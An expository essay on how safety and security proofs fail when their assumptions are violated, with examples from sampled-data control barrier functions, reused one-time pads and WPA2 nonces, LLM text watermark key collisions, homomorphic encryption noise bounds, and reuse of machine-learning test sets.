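The proof is valid only if the inequality holds at every moment, but a computer measures the state at a clock tick, chooses an action and holds it until the next tick. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) points out that satisfying the inequality only at the ticks does not guarantee safety.

A car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so its margin *h* is the distance to the wall minus 40 m. A computer checks every 0.1 seconds whether *h* is positive and brakes if it is not. At 40.5 m the check passes and the car keeps its speed. By the next check it has travelled 2 m and is 38.5 m from the wall. Even at full braking, this is 1.5 m too short to stop, so the car hits the wall.

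Replacing the simple check with the barrier inequality does not necessarily help. With α(*h*) = 40*h*, the inequality lets the margin shrink at up to 40 × 0.5 = 20 m/s when the car is 40.5 m away. The margin shrinks at exactly that rate at constant speed, so the check passes. A continuous controller would start to brake a moment later, but the computer does nothing for another 0.1 seconds.

Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, simulated a Segway that had to stay within half a metre of a fixed point. The ordinary barrier condition kept it there with 40 updates per second, but the Segway left the permitted range with 20 updates per second or when commands took effect 30 milliseconds late.

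### Faster sampling

Engineers usually respond by making the clock faster, and many robots update their commands more than 1,000 times a second. At that rate the car in the example could overshoot by at most 2 cm. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) proves that, for any acceptable size of violation, a fast enough clock keeps the system within a safe set enlarged by that amount, provided that the controller and the system's motion are suitably smooth and bounded. This guarantee is weaker because it no longer covers the original set. In the paper's simulation of one car following another, the system started on the boundary of the safe set, and the ordinary controller let it leave the set at every sampling rate shown.

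Bahati and colleagues then added a term to the controller that pushes the system away from the boundary. With a fast enough clock, this restores the guarantee for the original set. The formula for the required clock speed contains several constants that are hard to find in practice. It is also very conservative, because it assumes that the system always moves away from its last measured state as fast as it can.

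They therefore also proposed a controller without a fixed clock, which chooses a new action only when the barrier inequality is about to fail. Users no longer need to know the constants. But the proof requires continuous monitoring of the inequality, and a computer can check it only at intervals. A faster monitor would shorten those intervals but not eliminate them.

### The price of a corrected condition

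Other researchers keep the clock and make the condition at each tick stricter. Breeden and colleagues subtract an allowance for everything that might happen before the next tick. Their best version, written for an *h* that is positive in the safe set, is

$$\dot h(x_k,u_k) \ge -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h(x_k) + \frac{T}{2}\,\eta,$$

where *x*ₖ and *u*ₖ are the state and the action at the tick, *T* is the time between ticks and γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The last term is the allowance, in which η is a bound on how quickly ḣ can fall during the interval. At a time τ after the tick, the margin is then at least

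$$\left(1-\frac{\gamma\tau}{T}\right)h(x_k) + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\tau\,(T-\tau).$$

Neither part can be negative before the next tick, so the system stays safe the whole time.

If the car can only hold its speed or brake, the rate at which its margin shrinks never increases during an interval, so η is zero. With γ = 1, the margin at 40.5 m may shrink at no more than 0.5/0.1 = 5 m/s, and the car must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more. It may continue at full speed only while it is at least 42 m away. The correction therefore makes the car brake up to 2 m earlier, which is the distance it covers between two checks.

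A poor allowance for the time between controller updates can make a controller too cautious to do its task. For a simulated wheeled vehicle with a 0.1-second clock, Breeden and colleagues calculated an allowance of about 10⁵⁰ under an earlier published formula and 0.13 under their own. The earlier formula is mathematically valid, but the vehicle turned away from its target when using it. The allowance also keeps the system away from the boundary of the safe set. For the same vehicle, Breeden and colleagues' best formula excludes a strip about 0.013 units wide, while their two other formulas exclude at least 0.53 units. Making the clock ten times faster narrows the first strip by a factor of 100 and the others by a factor of 10.

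This mattered when the vehicle had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide. The best formula let it through, and all the others forced it to stop. Stopping is safe, but engineers will be tempted to loosen a proved condition if it blocks ordinary tasks.

Singletary and colleagues correct the problem by requiring the inequality to hold for every state the system could reach before the next tick. This correction kept the simulated Segway within its range. Near the boundary, a safe state may have no action that satisfies the stricter condition, and the system then switches to a backup controller. For commands that take effect late, they predict what the state will be when the command arrives, which works only if the model is accurate.

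In *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024) predict the margin at the next tick and limit how far it may fall below the current margin. This rule alone guarantees safety only at the ticks, because the system could leave the safe set and return between them. They therefore add a buffer δ that is at least the product of a bound on how steeply *h* changes from state to state, a bound on how fast the state moves, and the time between ticks. The prediction is usually approximate, so they add a further allowance for its error.

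One of the paper's simulations does not meet this requirement. An object starts with a speed of 2 and has to stay below position 10, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. Even ignoring the object's acceleration, the formula requires a buffer of at least 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, but the simulation used 0.01. The object did stay below the limit, but the theorem did not guarantee that it would. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a run can be safe without meeting it.

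## Random values used more than once

A controller that breaks a condition of its safety proof may still stay within its limits, but encryption that does so is less likely to stay secure, because an attacker may be looking for the broken condition. Many cryptographic proofs assume that a system uses a new value, often a random one, for every message. But generating and distributing new random values takes resources, and a system that must never repeat a value has to keep track of the ones it has used.

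### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a list of random digits that a sender and a receiver share in advance. The sender turns the message into digits, adds the pad to them digit by digit without carrying, and never uses that part of the pad again. The receiver subtracts the pad to recover the message. If *m* is the message and *k* the pad, the encrypted text is *c* = *m* + *k*.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that this method gives perfect secrecy:

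$$\Pr(m \mid c) = \Pr(m)$$

Someone who intercepts *c* learns only the message's length, however powerful their computers are. For any message and any encrypted text of the same length, exactly one pad turns the message into that text, and every pad is equally likely. The theorem assumes that the pad is random, secret, as long as the message, and used for only one message.

If the sender uses a pad twice, it cancels out:

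$$c_1 - c_2 = (m_1 + k) - (m_2 + k) = m_1 - m_2$$

For example, the pad 5846 turns the messages 3721 and 3105 into 8567 and 8941. Subtracting the second encrypted text from the first, again digit by digit, gives 0626, and so does subtracting the second message from the first. Anyone who guesses one message can therefore work out the other. If the other message makes sense, the guess was probably right.

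### Duplicate pads in Soviet telegrams

During the Second World War, Soviet diplomats and spies encrypted their telegrams with one-time pads. A clerk first replaced words and phrases with four-digit numbers from a codebook, then added digits from the pad. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) recounts that Moscow learned in 1941 that the Germans were trying to exploit a captured Soviet codebook. The secrecy of the telegrams depended on the pads, so this was not alarming in itself, and the KGB did not replace the codebook until late 1943.

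That reasoning was correct as long as every pad was unique. For a few months in early 1942, however, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into separate pads. Nobody knows exactly why, but Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, thinks the likely reason was the pressure of war as German armies approached Moscow. The duplicates often had different page numbers and went to different users, so a clerk could use every page exactly once and still break the theorem's assumption.

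In autumn 1943, an American army codebreaker, Richard Hallock, found evidence in Soviet trade telegrams that pad pages had been duplicated. A year later, his colleagues found a method that revealed hundreds of matches between the trade pads and the KGB's pads. They still had to reconstruct the codebook, and they couldn't read even parts of a KGB telegram until 1946. Hatch notes that using a page twice did not ensure that anyone could recover the messages.

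The success rate depended heavily on the number of duplicates. According to *The Venona Story*, a history published by the US National Security Agency, the codebreakers could read 1.8% of the telegrams that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1942, 15% of those from 1943 and 49% of those from 1944. They never solved the passages that the duplication did not affect, although the project ran until 1980. Shannon's guarantee thus failed only where pages had been duplicated.

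Benson and Warner believe that Soviet agents eventually told Moscow about the flaw. By the time the Soviets saw its consequences in the late 1940s, they had already used most of the duplicate pages and the Americans had the telegrams, so new pads could not make the old messages secret again.

### Nonces

A pad must be as long as everything it encrypts, which is impractical for most uses. Modern systems therefore often use a short secret key to generate a long stream of bits that looks random to anyone without the key, and combine this stream with the message as if it were a pad. This shortcut weakens Shannon's guarantee because the message is secret only from attackers with limited computing power, and only if the method for generating the stream is sound.

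The system also needs a different stream for each message. It gets one by combining the key with a *nonce*, a value that it must use only once with a given key. The nonce does not have to be secret or random, so a counter will do. But if a nonce repeats with the same key, the stream repeats too, and subtracting one encrypted message from the other cancels the stream, as with a reused pad. With some ciphers, an attacker can also use the repetition to forge messages.

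### Two proofs and the gap between them

The WPA2 security protocol has protected Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. A device and an access point, such as a home router, exchange four messages to agree on a key. They then encrypt their traffic with this key, using a packet counter as the nonce.

In 2005, Changhua He and four colleagues published a proof that the handshake produces a secret key, even if an attacker tampers with its messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure if the key is secret and no nonce repeats. Green (2017) writes in *Falling through the KRACKs* that people had looked closely at the handshake and at the encryption, but apparently never at how the two worked together.

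Neither proof covered the *installation* of the key, when a device starts to encrypt with it and resets the packet counter. WPA2 allowed a device to install the same key more than once. Radio messages sometimes get lost, so an access point that receives no confirmation resends its last handshake message. A device that had already installed the key would then reinstall it and reset the counter, and its next packets would reuse old nonces.

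Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that an attacker could deliberately cause this reuse and then decrypt traffic. Because the fault was in the standard, every implementation was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. They also observed that the attacks did not violate any property the handshake proofs had established. The handshake still produced a secret key, which the attacker did not need to learn. The theorems about the handshake and the encryption were both still true, but the encryption no longer met the condition its proof required.

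A Wi-Fi program common on Linux, and used in modified form by Android 6.0, also had a flaw that replaced the key with all zeros when the program installed it a second time. The apparent cause was a remark in the standard suggesting that devices clear the key from memory after installing it, which is a sensible precaution if they install each key only once. At the time, 31.2% of Android devices had this flaw.

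The gap existed from the beginning, because the 2005 proof model was simpler than WPA2 itself. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the model, any one of which would have hidden the attacks. The model left out the properties of the encryption. Of the protocol's counters, it included only the one for group keys and assumed that this counter always increases, which is not true of devices that follow the standard. It also treated each handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, without the repetitions that can reset a counter.

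### A model that includes nonce reuse

In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures but argued only informally that they would work. The standards body adopted a slightly different one. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) reported a way around this official countermeasure in *Release the Kraken*. Because of an interaction with a power-saving mode, devices could still reinstall a group key, which protects messages that an access point sends to all its devices. They concluded that key reinstallation was harder to prevent than they had expected and recommended a formal model of the standard.

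Cremers and colleagues built a formal model of the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 that includes the handshakes, retransmissions, power-saving mode and message encryption. Such models traditionally assume that an attacker without the key cannot decrypt anything. Theirs adds a rule that reveals the key to anyone who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce. Reusing a nonce usually does less damage than that, so the rule makes the attacker stronger than necessary, and a proof against this attacker also covers weaker ones.

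They first left out the countermeasures and confirmed that the known attacks appeared in the model. Then they added two rules that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested:

- A device must not reset the nonce of a key that it has currently installed.
- A device must delete its group key before it enters the power-saving mode.

With these rules, Cremers and colleagues proved that the session keys and group keys stay secret and that the two sides of the handshake authenticate each other. The proof has about 70 parts, and checking it takes a computer around two hours. Nearly all of that time goes into two intermediate results, which establish that the access point and the device never reuse a nonce when they encrypt messages, as the proofs for the encryption had assumed.

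The new guarantee also has conditions. A session key is secret only if nobody has leaked the shared secret that the device and the access point used to derive it, and one leaked secret on the network is enough to expose the group keys. A device that receives group messages might also still reinstall a group key, which could allow an attacker to replay old messages. Cremers and colleagues found no such attack but did not prove it impossible.

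Their proof is about the standard, which a manufacturer can still implement incorrectly, just as a verified cryptographic library can have bugs in its unverified parts. For instance, some Wi-Fi chips kept sending encrypted messages after a device had disconnected. This flaw, known as Kr00k, did not contradict the proof, because the standard does not allow that behavior.

### Watermarks and repeated questions

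Some watermarks for AI-generated text also depend on fresh random values. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, the software can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "yes" if the number is below 0.7 and "no" otherwise.

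The software can add a watermark by computing that number from a secret key and the preceding few tokens. The number looks random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recompute the numbers and test whether the text follows them more closely than chance would explain.

Researchers call such a watermark *distortion-free* if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. For every token *x*,

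$$\mathbb{E}_k[P_k(x)] = P(x)$$

where *P* is the original probability, *P*ₖ is the probability after watermarking with the value *k*, and the average is over all values of *k*. In the example, "yes" still has a 70% chance if *k* is fresh.

Now suppose that two people ask the same question. The secret key and the preceding tokens are the same, so the software computes the same number and both answers start with the same word. Without the watermark, the probability that both start with "yes" would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With it, the probability is 0.7. Each answer has the right probabilities on its own, but the pair does not. (Reused random noise can cause similar trouble for certificates that a classifier's answer is stable.)

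Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish three guarantees in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*. A watermark can preserve the model's probabilities for a single token, for one complete response, or for any number of responses together. They show that the existing distortion-free watermarks they examined preserve the probabilities for one response, but not for several together once random values repeat.

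They also proved that no watermark can keep the guarantee for arbitrarily many responses if values repeat. Two tokens that share a value *k* are both *x* with probability *P*ₖ(*x*)², and the guarantee requires the average of this over all *k* to equal *P*(*x*)². Since the average of *P*ₖ(*x*) is *P*(*x*), that is possible only if *P*ₖ(*x*) is the same for every *k*, in which case the watermark doesn't change any probabilities and can't be detected.

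Software could use a new secret key for every response, but the detector would then have to try all of them. If each key wrongly flags an unmarked text with probability *p*, then *M* keys wrongly flag it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^M.$$

With a 1% error rate per key and 100 keys, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more watermarked texts. Wu and colleagues leave open whether anyone could design an unlimited supply of values that avoids the problem.

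To measure the effect, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the average scores with those of the same model without a watermark. For translations, two unmarked sets of responses differed by about 0.8 points per prompt on BLEU, a common measure of translation quality. With two widely studied distortion-free watermarks, the difference was about 5.5 points. This figure counts changes in either direction, so it does not mean that the watermarks made translations worse overall. Some prompts repeatedly got unusually good translations, while others repeatedly got unusually bad ones. When the researchers generated only one response per prompt, they found no significant loss of quality in the tasks they examined.

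### The guarantee of SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. The software draws candidate tokens from the model and compares them in pairs over several rounds. Pseudorandom scores decide which candidates advance, and the last one left becomes the next token in the text. The scores depend on a secret key and, in the published experiments, on the preceding four tokens.

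Those four tokens may occur again later in the same response, and the software would reuse their scores. To avoid this, it keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used and leaves out the watermark when one of them recurs. Dathathri and colleagues prove that if the list covers only the current response, the watermark preserves the probabilities of a single response, averaged over the random values. They call such a watermark "single-sequence non-distortionary" and acknowledge that it somewhat reduces the variety between responses.

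A list that covers the last *K* responses extends the guarantee to *K* responses. This does not contradict the impossibility proof by Wu and colleagues, because the software leaves some tokens without a watermark to avoid reusing random values. Extending the guarantee this way makes the watermark harder to detect and requires more computation. Dathathri and colleagues used *K* = 1 for most of their experiments.

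They also compared users' ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. The rates of positive and negative ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. This supports the claim that the watermark does not lower the quality of individual responses, but the comparison did not test whether several responses to the same question vary as much as they would without it.

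### Designs that limit the damage

Wu and colleagues proposed a watermark that reduces the effect of repeated values instead of trying to avoid them. It puts all possible tokens in a pseudorandom order and splits their total probability into two equal halves. It then lowers the first half's share to β, raises the second's to 1 − β, and draws the next token truly at random. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers even if the software reuses a value. At β = 0.5 the probabilities are unchanged, so there is no watermark.

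The proof guarantees that the distortion from repeated values shrinks as β rises, but the distortion disappears only when the watermark is gone too. In the translation test, the difference from the unmarked model fell from 1.24 points at β = 0 to 0.86 at β = 0.3, which is close to the difference between two unmarked sets. However, in a separate test at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of watermarked texts detected fell from 95% to 41%.

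Phillip Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton introduced *misuse-resistant* encryption schemes in 2006, and AES-GCM-SIV is a well-known later example. Such a scheme first computes a short tag from the key, the nonce and the entire message, then uses the tag to generate the stream that encrypts the message. Two different messages almost certainly get different tags, and therefore different streams, even if they share a nonce.

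If nonces never repeat, the scheme gives the usual secrecy guarantee. If one repeats, an attacker can tell whether two messages with that nonce were identical, but cannot feasibly learn anything else about their content or forge a new message. These guarantees allow for a small probability of failure, which grows as the system encrypts more data. The sender has to process the whole message before encrypting any of it, which is inconvenient for long or live transmissions.

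A misuse-resistant cipher would probably have prevented most of the decryption in the WPA2 attacks. It would not have prevented the replaying of old messages, because reinstalling a key also reset the counter that a device used to recognise messages it had already received.

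## Estimated error bounds in homomorphic encryption

The encryption methods in the last section protect a message while it travels or sits in storage. *Homomorphic encryption* also lets someone compute on a message without decrypting it. A hospital could send encrypted patient records to a cloud company, which would calculate a statistic from them and return an encrypted result that only the hospital can read. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that allowed arbitrary computations.

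Homomorphic encryption schemes hide messages with small random errors, which grow with every computation. Engineers often estimate this growth instead of proving a limit on it. If the errors grow too large, the result is wrong, and in 2024 researchers showed that wrong results can reveal the secret key.

### Why the noise grows

Most current schemes are variants of one design. The secret key is a list of numbers *s*. To encrypt a message *m*, the software draws a random list *a* and computes

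$$b = a\cdot s + \Delta m + e$$

where *a·s* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, Δ is a large fixed number, and *e* is a small random error called *noise*. (All of this happens modulo a large number *q*.) The encrypted message consists of *a* and *b*. Someone with the key subtracts *a·s*, which leaves Δ*m* + *e*, and rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ. The answer is correct as long as the noise is smaller than Δ/2. Without noise, anyone who had enough encryptions of known messages could find *s* by solving ordinary linear equations.

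Adding two encrypted messages also adds their noise. Suppose Δ is 100 and an encryption of 0 has noise of 3. If a server adds this ciphertext to itself, the noise becomes 6, and further doublings raise it to 12, 24 and 48. The fifth doubling makes it 96, which rounds to 100, so the result decrypts to 1 instead of 0. Multiplication usually increases the noise much faster.

Engineers can leave more room for noise by making *q* larger, but this slows the computation and weakens the encryption unless other parameters grow too. They can also use *bootstrapping*, a slow operation that reduces the noise to a standard level.

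### Worst-case bounds and average-case estimates

To choose the parameters, engineers need to know how large the noise will get. A worst-case bound assumes that all errors are as large as possible and have the same sign. If 10,000 ciphertexts each have a noise of at most 20, their sum has a noise of at most 200,000. This bound is certain but very pessimistic, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel out. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of the sum is √10,000 × 5 = 500, and a total above 5,000 is extraordinarily unlikely.

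An average-case estimate uses this cancellation to justify smaller and faster parameters. According to *Accurate BGV Parameters Selection* (Biasioli, Marcolla and colleagues, 2025), average-case estimation has become the prevailing method, partly because worst-case bounds were so far from the measured noise.

However, the estimate assumes that the errors are independent. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, give the example of a ciphertext that a server adds to itself. Both copies have the same error, so nothing cancels, and *k* doublings multiply the noise by 2ᵏ, whereas the formula for independent errors predicts 2ᵏᐟ². Even the errors in separately encrypted messages are not fully independent, because they contain terms from the same key. Biasioli and colleagues found that common estimates for two major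 schemes are often too low for this reason, and they derived a correction for one of the schemes.

### The equivalence theorem

The usual security definition for homomorphic encryption is IND-CPA. An attacker chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker can do noticeably better than chance at guessing which one was encrypted, even if they can encrypt other messages of their choice. This definition does not cover what an attacker might learn from decrypted results.

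In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that this omission matters for *approximate* schemes, which people use for tasks such as machine learning where a slightly inaccurate result is good enough. The best-known one, CKKS, does not round the noise away. Someone who encrypts 0 and sees the decrypted result therefore sees the noise, which leaves the key as the only unknown in the equation above. CKKS can leak its key like this even though it satisfies the ordinary notion of security.

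Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger notion, IND-CPA-D. The attacker may also see the decryption of any result whose correct value the attacker should already know. For *exact* schemes, which do round the noise away, they proved that the two notions are equivalent. The argument is short. Suppose the attacker knows the messages and the function *f* that the server computed. Then

$$\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Eval}(f,\mathrm{Enc}(m_1),\dots,\mathrm{Enc}(m_k))\big)=f(m_1,\dots,m_k),$$

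where Enc encrypts, Eval computes on encrypted data and Dec decrypts. The attacker could have worked out the right-hand side alone, so seeing the left-hand side gives no new information.

The security argument for exact schemes requires decryption to fail with at most negligible probability. An attacker who sees a wrong decryption learns that the noise was large, which the attacker could not have worked out alone. Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) pointed out that almost all competitive implementations of exact schemes had given up this condition. *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes* (Stehlé, 2024), by one of those colleagues, put the failure rates in most libraries between 2⁻¹⁵ and 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in 33,000 to one in a quadrillion). Developers accepted these rates because tolerating failures made the schemes faster and because the main use of homomorphic encryption needs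 only the ordinary notion of security.

A user would hardly notice one wrong answer in a trillion (a failure rate of about 2⁻⁴⁰), and the difference between this and perfect correctness was easy to overlook in theory too. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022) mention a relaxed form of correctness, in which the equation holds only with high probability, and write that they will not distinguish it from the strict form. The theorem still holds if the probability of failure is negligible. But 128 bits of security would normally call for a failure rate near 2⁻¹²⁸, which is 2⁸⁸ times smaller than 2⁻⁴⁰.

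### Which libraries broke

Cheon and colleagues described attacks on all the major exact schemes. At about the same time, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues independently attacked several widely used libraries (*On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*).

| Library | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFHE, default settings for the BFV scheme | Cheon and colleagues broke it in practice | The library expected far less noise than the computation produced |
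| TFHE-rs, default settings | Cheon and colleagues simulated an attack | About one decryption in 2⁴⁰ was wrong |
| SEAL, OpenFHE, Lattigo and TFHElib | Checri and colleagues recovered keys in practice | The libraries still decrypted results after the noise had passed the limit |
| HElib | The attack by Checri and colleagues failed | The library tracks a bound on the noise and returns nothing if the bound is too high |

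The attack on OpenFHE took almost no time because it needed only additions. The library's estimated probability of a wrong decryption was about 2⁻²²⁷. The estimate for TFHE-rs was much higher, yet that library was harder to attack. In the simulation, 256 wrong decryptions were enough to find the key, but Stehlé calculated that collecting them would take about 65,000 (2¹⁶) years of processor time. Checri and colleagues usually needed between a few minutes and a little over an hour on a laptop.

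None of this refuted the ordinary guarantee, which is enough for the hospital if it keeps its results private. It may not be enough if the hospital publishes them or asks the company to repeat a computation whose result looked strange, since that request reveals that a decryption probably failed. The danger is greatest in *threshold* schemes, where several parties each hold a share of the key and all see the decrypted result. Checri and colleagues showed that any of these parties could recover the whole key unless the scheme has additional protection. The security proofs for such schemes already require extra noise during decryption, which provides this protection if developers add enough of it.

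Zama, the company that develops TFHE-rs, disputes part of this. *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (Bernard, Joye and colleagues, 2025) argues that multiplying a ciphertext by a large number until the noise overflows is not an attack, because a properly built computation would have bootstrapped first. This objection does not apply to the simulated attack on TFHE-rs, which exploits failures of bootstrapping itself.

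### A bound for the wrong computation

OpenFHE used a worst-case bound for additions, so its failure did not come from an average-case estimate. When setting up the library, the user states how many additions the program will perform. According to an answer in the project's forum thread *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks*, OpenFHE treated these additions as being on separate inputs, so it multiplied the noise by *k* for *k* additions.

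The attack instead doubled the same ciphertext 44 times. OpenFHE allowed for 44 times the original noise, but the noise actually grew by a factor of 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion. Even the average-case formula, applied to each doubling, would have predicted a factor of about four million. The bound was valid for the computation on which OpenFHE based it, as the Ariane engineers' reasoning was valid for Ariane 4.

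Stehlé calls this an error in how OpenFHE handles the bounds. The forum answer attributes it to the library's limited way of describing a computation, and adds that the user should have entered 2ⁿ additions instead of *n*. The two accounts agree on the arithmetic, but a user who performs 44 additions is unlikely to think of entering 18 trillion, so it seems fair to put most of the responsibility on the library. Its documentation, *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption*, describes an attacker who can perform only valid operations, and all 44 additions were valid.

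Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) responded with application-specific security definitions, in which the developer first declares which computations the system will run and the guarantee covers only those. The general definition lets an attacker choose any computation, which often requires impractically large parameters. Alexandru and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on OpenFHE's version of CKKS misused the library by choosing parameters for one computation and then running another, but they acknowledge that these attacks were legitimate under the general definition.

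The new guarantee is weaker, but it matches how people use the libraries. Someone now has to check that the program being run is the one the developer declared. OpenFHE added a validator for application specifications in version 1.2.0. Bergamaschi and colleagues rely on a similar restriction, that every computation starts from fresh, independent ciphertexts. Average-case estimates are then accurate enough, but enforcing the restriction may require cryptographic proofs that the server did what it was supposed to.

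Some restriction of this kind seems unavoidable. *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes* (Checri, Clet and colleagues, 2026) proves that no scheme in a broad class can satisfy the general definition. The class includes the basic forms of all the major schemes, if they allow additions without bootstrapping immediately afterwards. Repeated additions eventually make these schemes decrypt incorrectly, so the result is consistent with the equivalence theorem.

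### Smaller failure rates

Developers can also restore the theorem's assumption by making wrong decryptions negligibly rare. OpenFHE 1.2.0 added parameter sets for the family of schemes that includes TFHE, with a failure rate below 2⁻¹²⁰. In September 2024, Zama lowered the rate in its TFHE-rs library from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁶⁴. The default is now at most 2⁻¹²⁸ for each bootstrapping, according to Zama's *Security and cryptography* documentation. Users who need only the ordinary notion of security can still choose 2⁻⁶⁴.

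Lower failure rates normally require larger parameters. For one common type of data, lowering the rate from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁶⁴ lengthened the key from 761 to 834 bits, which adds work to every bootstrapping. Bernard and colleagues found a way to lower the rate further with much less added computation. Most failures in TFHE come from a stage of bootstrapping that rounds the numbers in a ciphertext to a coarser scale. Anyone can see the individual rounding errors, but their combined effect depends on the secret key. The software therefore calculates how large the effect is likely to be across all possible keys. If it might be too large, the software adds an encryption of 0, which changes the numbers but not the message, and tries again.

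This reduces the failure rate from 2⁻⁶⁴ to roughly 2⁻¹²⁸, with about 50 attempts on average. One rounding takes about 1/150,000 as long as the main step of bootstrapping, so 50 of them add about 0.03% to that step's running time. TFHE-rs uses this method for its default settings on ordinary processors.

The figure of 2⁻¹²⁸ is still an estimate, because it assumes that the combined rounding error follows a normal distribution. Bernard and colleagues checked this assumption for several ciphertexts by trying 65,536 random keys on each, and the fit was close. But events with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ are too rare to appear in any simulation, and rare events are what matter here. Stehlé had recommended both a tiny failure rate and an end to heuristic noise analysis, and the new default adopts only the first. Bernard and colleagues also describe a version of their test that guarantees a bound on the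 rounding error by assuming the worst possible key. In one experiment, it needed about 680 attempts on average.

A low failure rate also depends on the noise in a fresh ciphertext being random. Someone who encrypts data with a public key could choose unfavourable noise, so Bernard and colleagues defined a still stronger notion that allows for this. In *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) recovered keys within 10 minutes from a newer, much faster kind of bootstrapping, even when its failure rate was negligible. They proposed a repair that adds almost no computing time.

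### Extra noise for approximate schemes

CKKS cannot use the same remedy, because its results always contain some noise. Li, Micciancio and colleagues proved in 2022 that CKKS satisfies the stronger notion if the software adds enough noise to each decrypted result to mask the original noise. The added noise has to match the worst-case bound, which makes the results less precise. According to Bergamaschi and colleagues, only 8 or 16 bits of precision remain with reasonable parameters.

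An obvious shortcut is to estimate the noise in each ciphertext and add only as much noise as that ciphertext needs. The 2022 paper showed that this is not secure, although its attack on CKKS could only distinguish between encrypted messages, not recover the key. OpenFHE nevertheless supported a variant of CKKS based on such estimates. In 2026, Checri and colleagues recovered that variant's full secret key in hours on an average laptop.

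## Test and calibration samples used more than once

Average-case noise estimates can fail because they treat related errors as independent, and statistical guarantees for machine-learning models can fail in a similar way. Most of these guarantees assume that the test cases influenced neither the model nor the question asked about it. But labelled cases are expensive, so people reuse them, often after earlier results have shaped the next question.

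### One test set for many models

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly. Its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all the cases it could encounter, may be lower, because the test set may happen to contain many easy cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this. If the developers finished the model before they drew *n* test cases at random, then

$$\Pr(\text{measured accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}\ge t)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

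With 1,000 cases, the right-hand side is 5% at *t* = 0.039. The developers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 86.1%, which is 3.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

If engineers test 100 models and report the best, they will tend to pick one whose score was raised by luck. They can correct for this by allowing each model only a 0.05% chance of error, so that the chances add up to at most 5%. This raises the margin to 6.2 points.

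The correction works only if the developers chose all 100 models before they saw any scores. Usually they look at a score, change the model and test again, so the hundredth model depends on the 99 earlier scores and therefore on the test cases. The calculation then has to allow for every model they might have built with different test cases. Each score has 1,001 possible values, so there are about 10²⁹⁷ possible sequences of 99 scores. Allowing for a different hundredth model after each sequence gives a margin of about 59 points, which is too wide for the test to provide a useful guarantee.

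That is a worst case, but the problem does occur in practice. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) cite the competitions run by the company Kaggle. Participants submit a model, see its score on a public leaderboard and submit an improved one. At the end, Kaggle evaluates the best entries on an unused test set, and the new scores often show that participants had fitted their models to the test set behind the leaderboard. The textbook solution is to test each model on fresh cases, but if the developers divided their 1,000 cases among 100 models, each model would get ten cases and a margin of 39 points.

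### A reusable holdout set

A single round of feedback from a test set can make its results seriously misleading. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which each case had 10,000 random attributes and a random label with two equally likely values, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new cases. There were 10,000 cases in the training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set, which is a test set kept back from training. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, dropping any whose correlation was weak in either. The analyst then kept the 500 with the strongest training correlations and used their majority vote to predict the label.

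This classifier, a vote of 500 attributes, scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Each attribute happened to match the holdout labels slightly better than chance, and the vote added up these coincidences. Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points if the classifier had been chosen without the holdout set.

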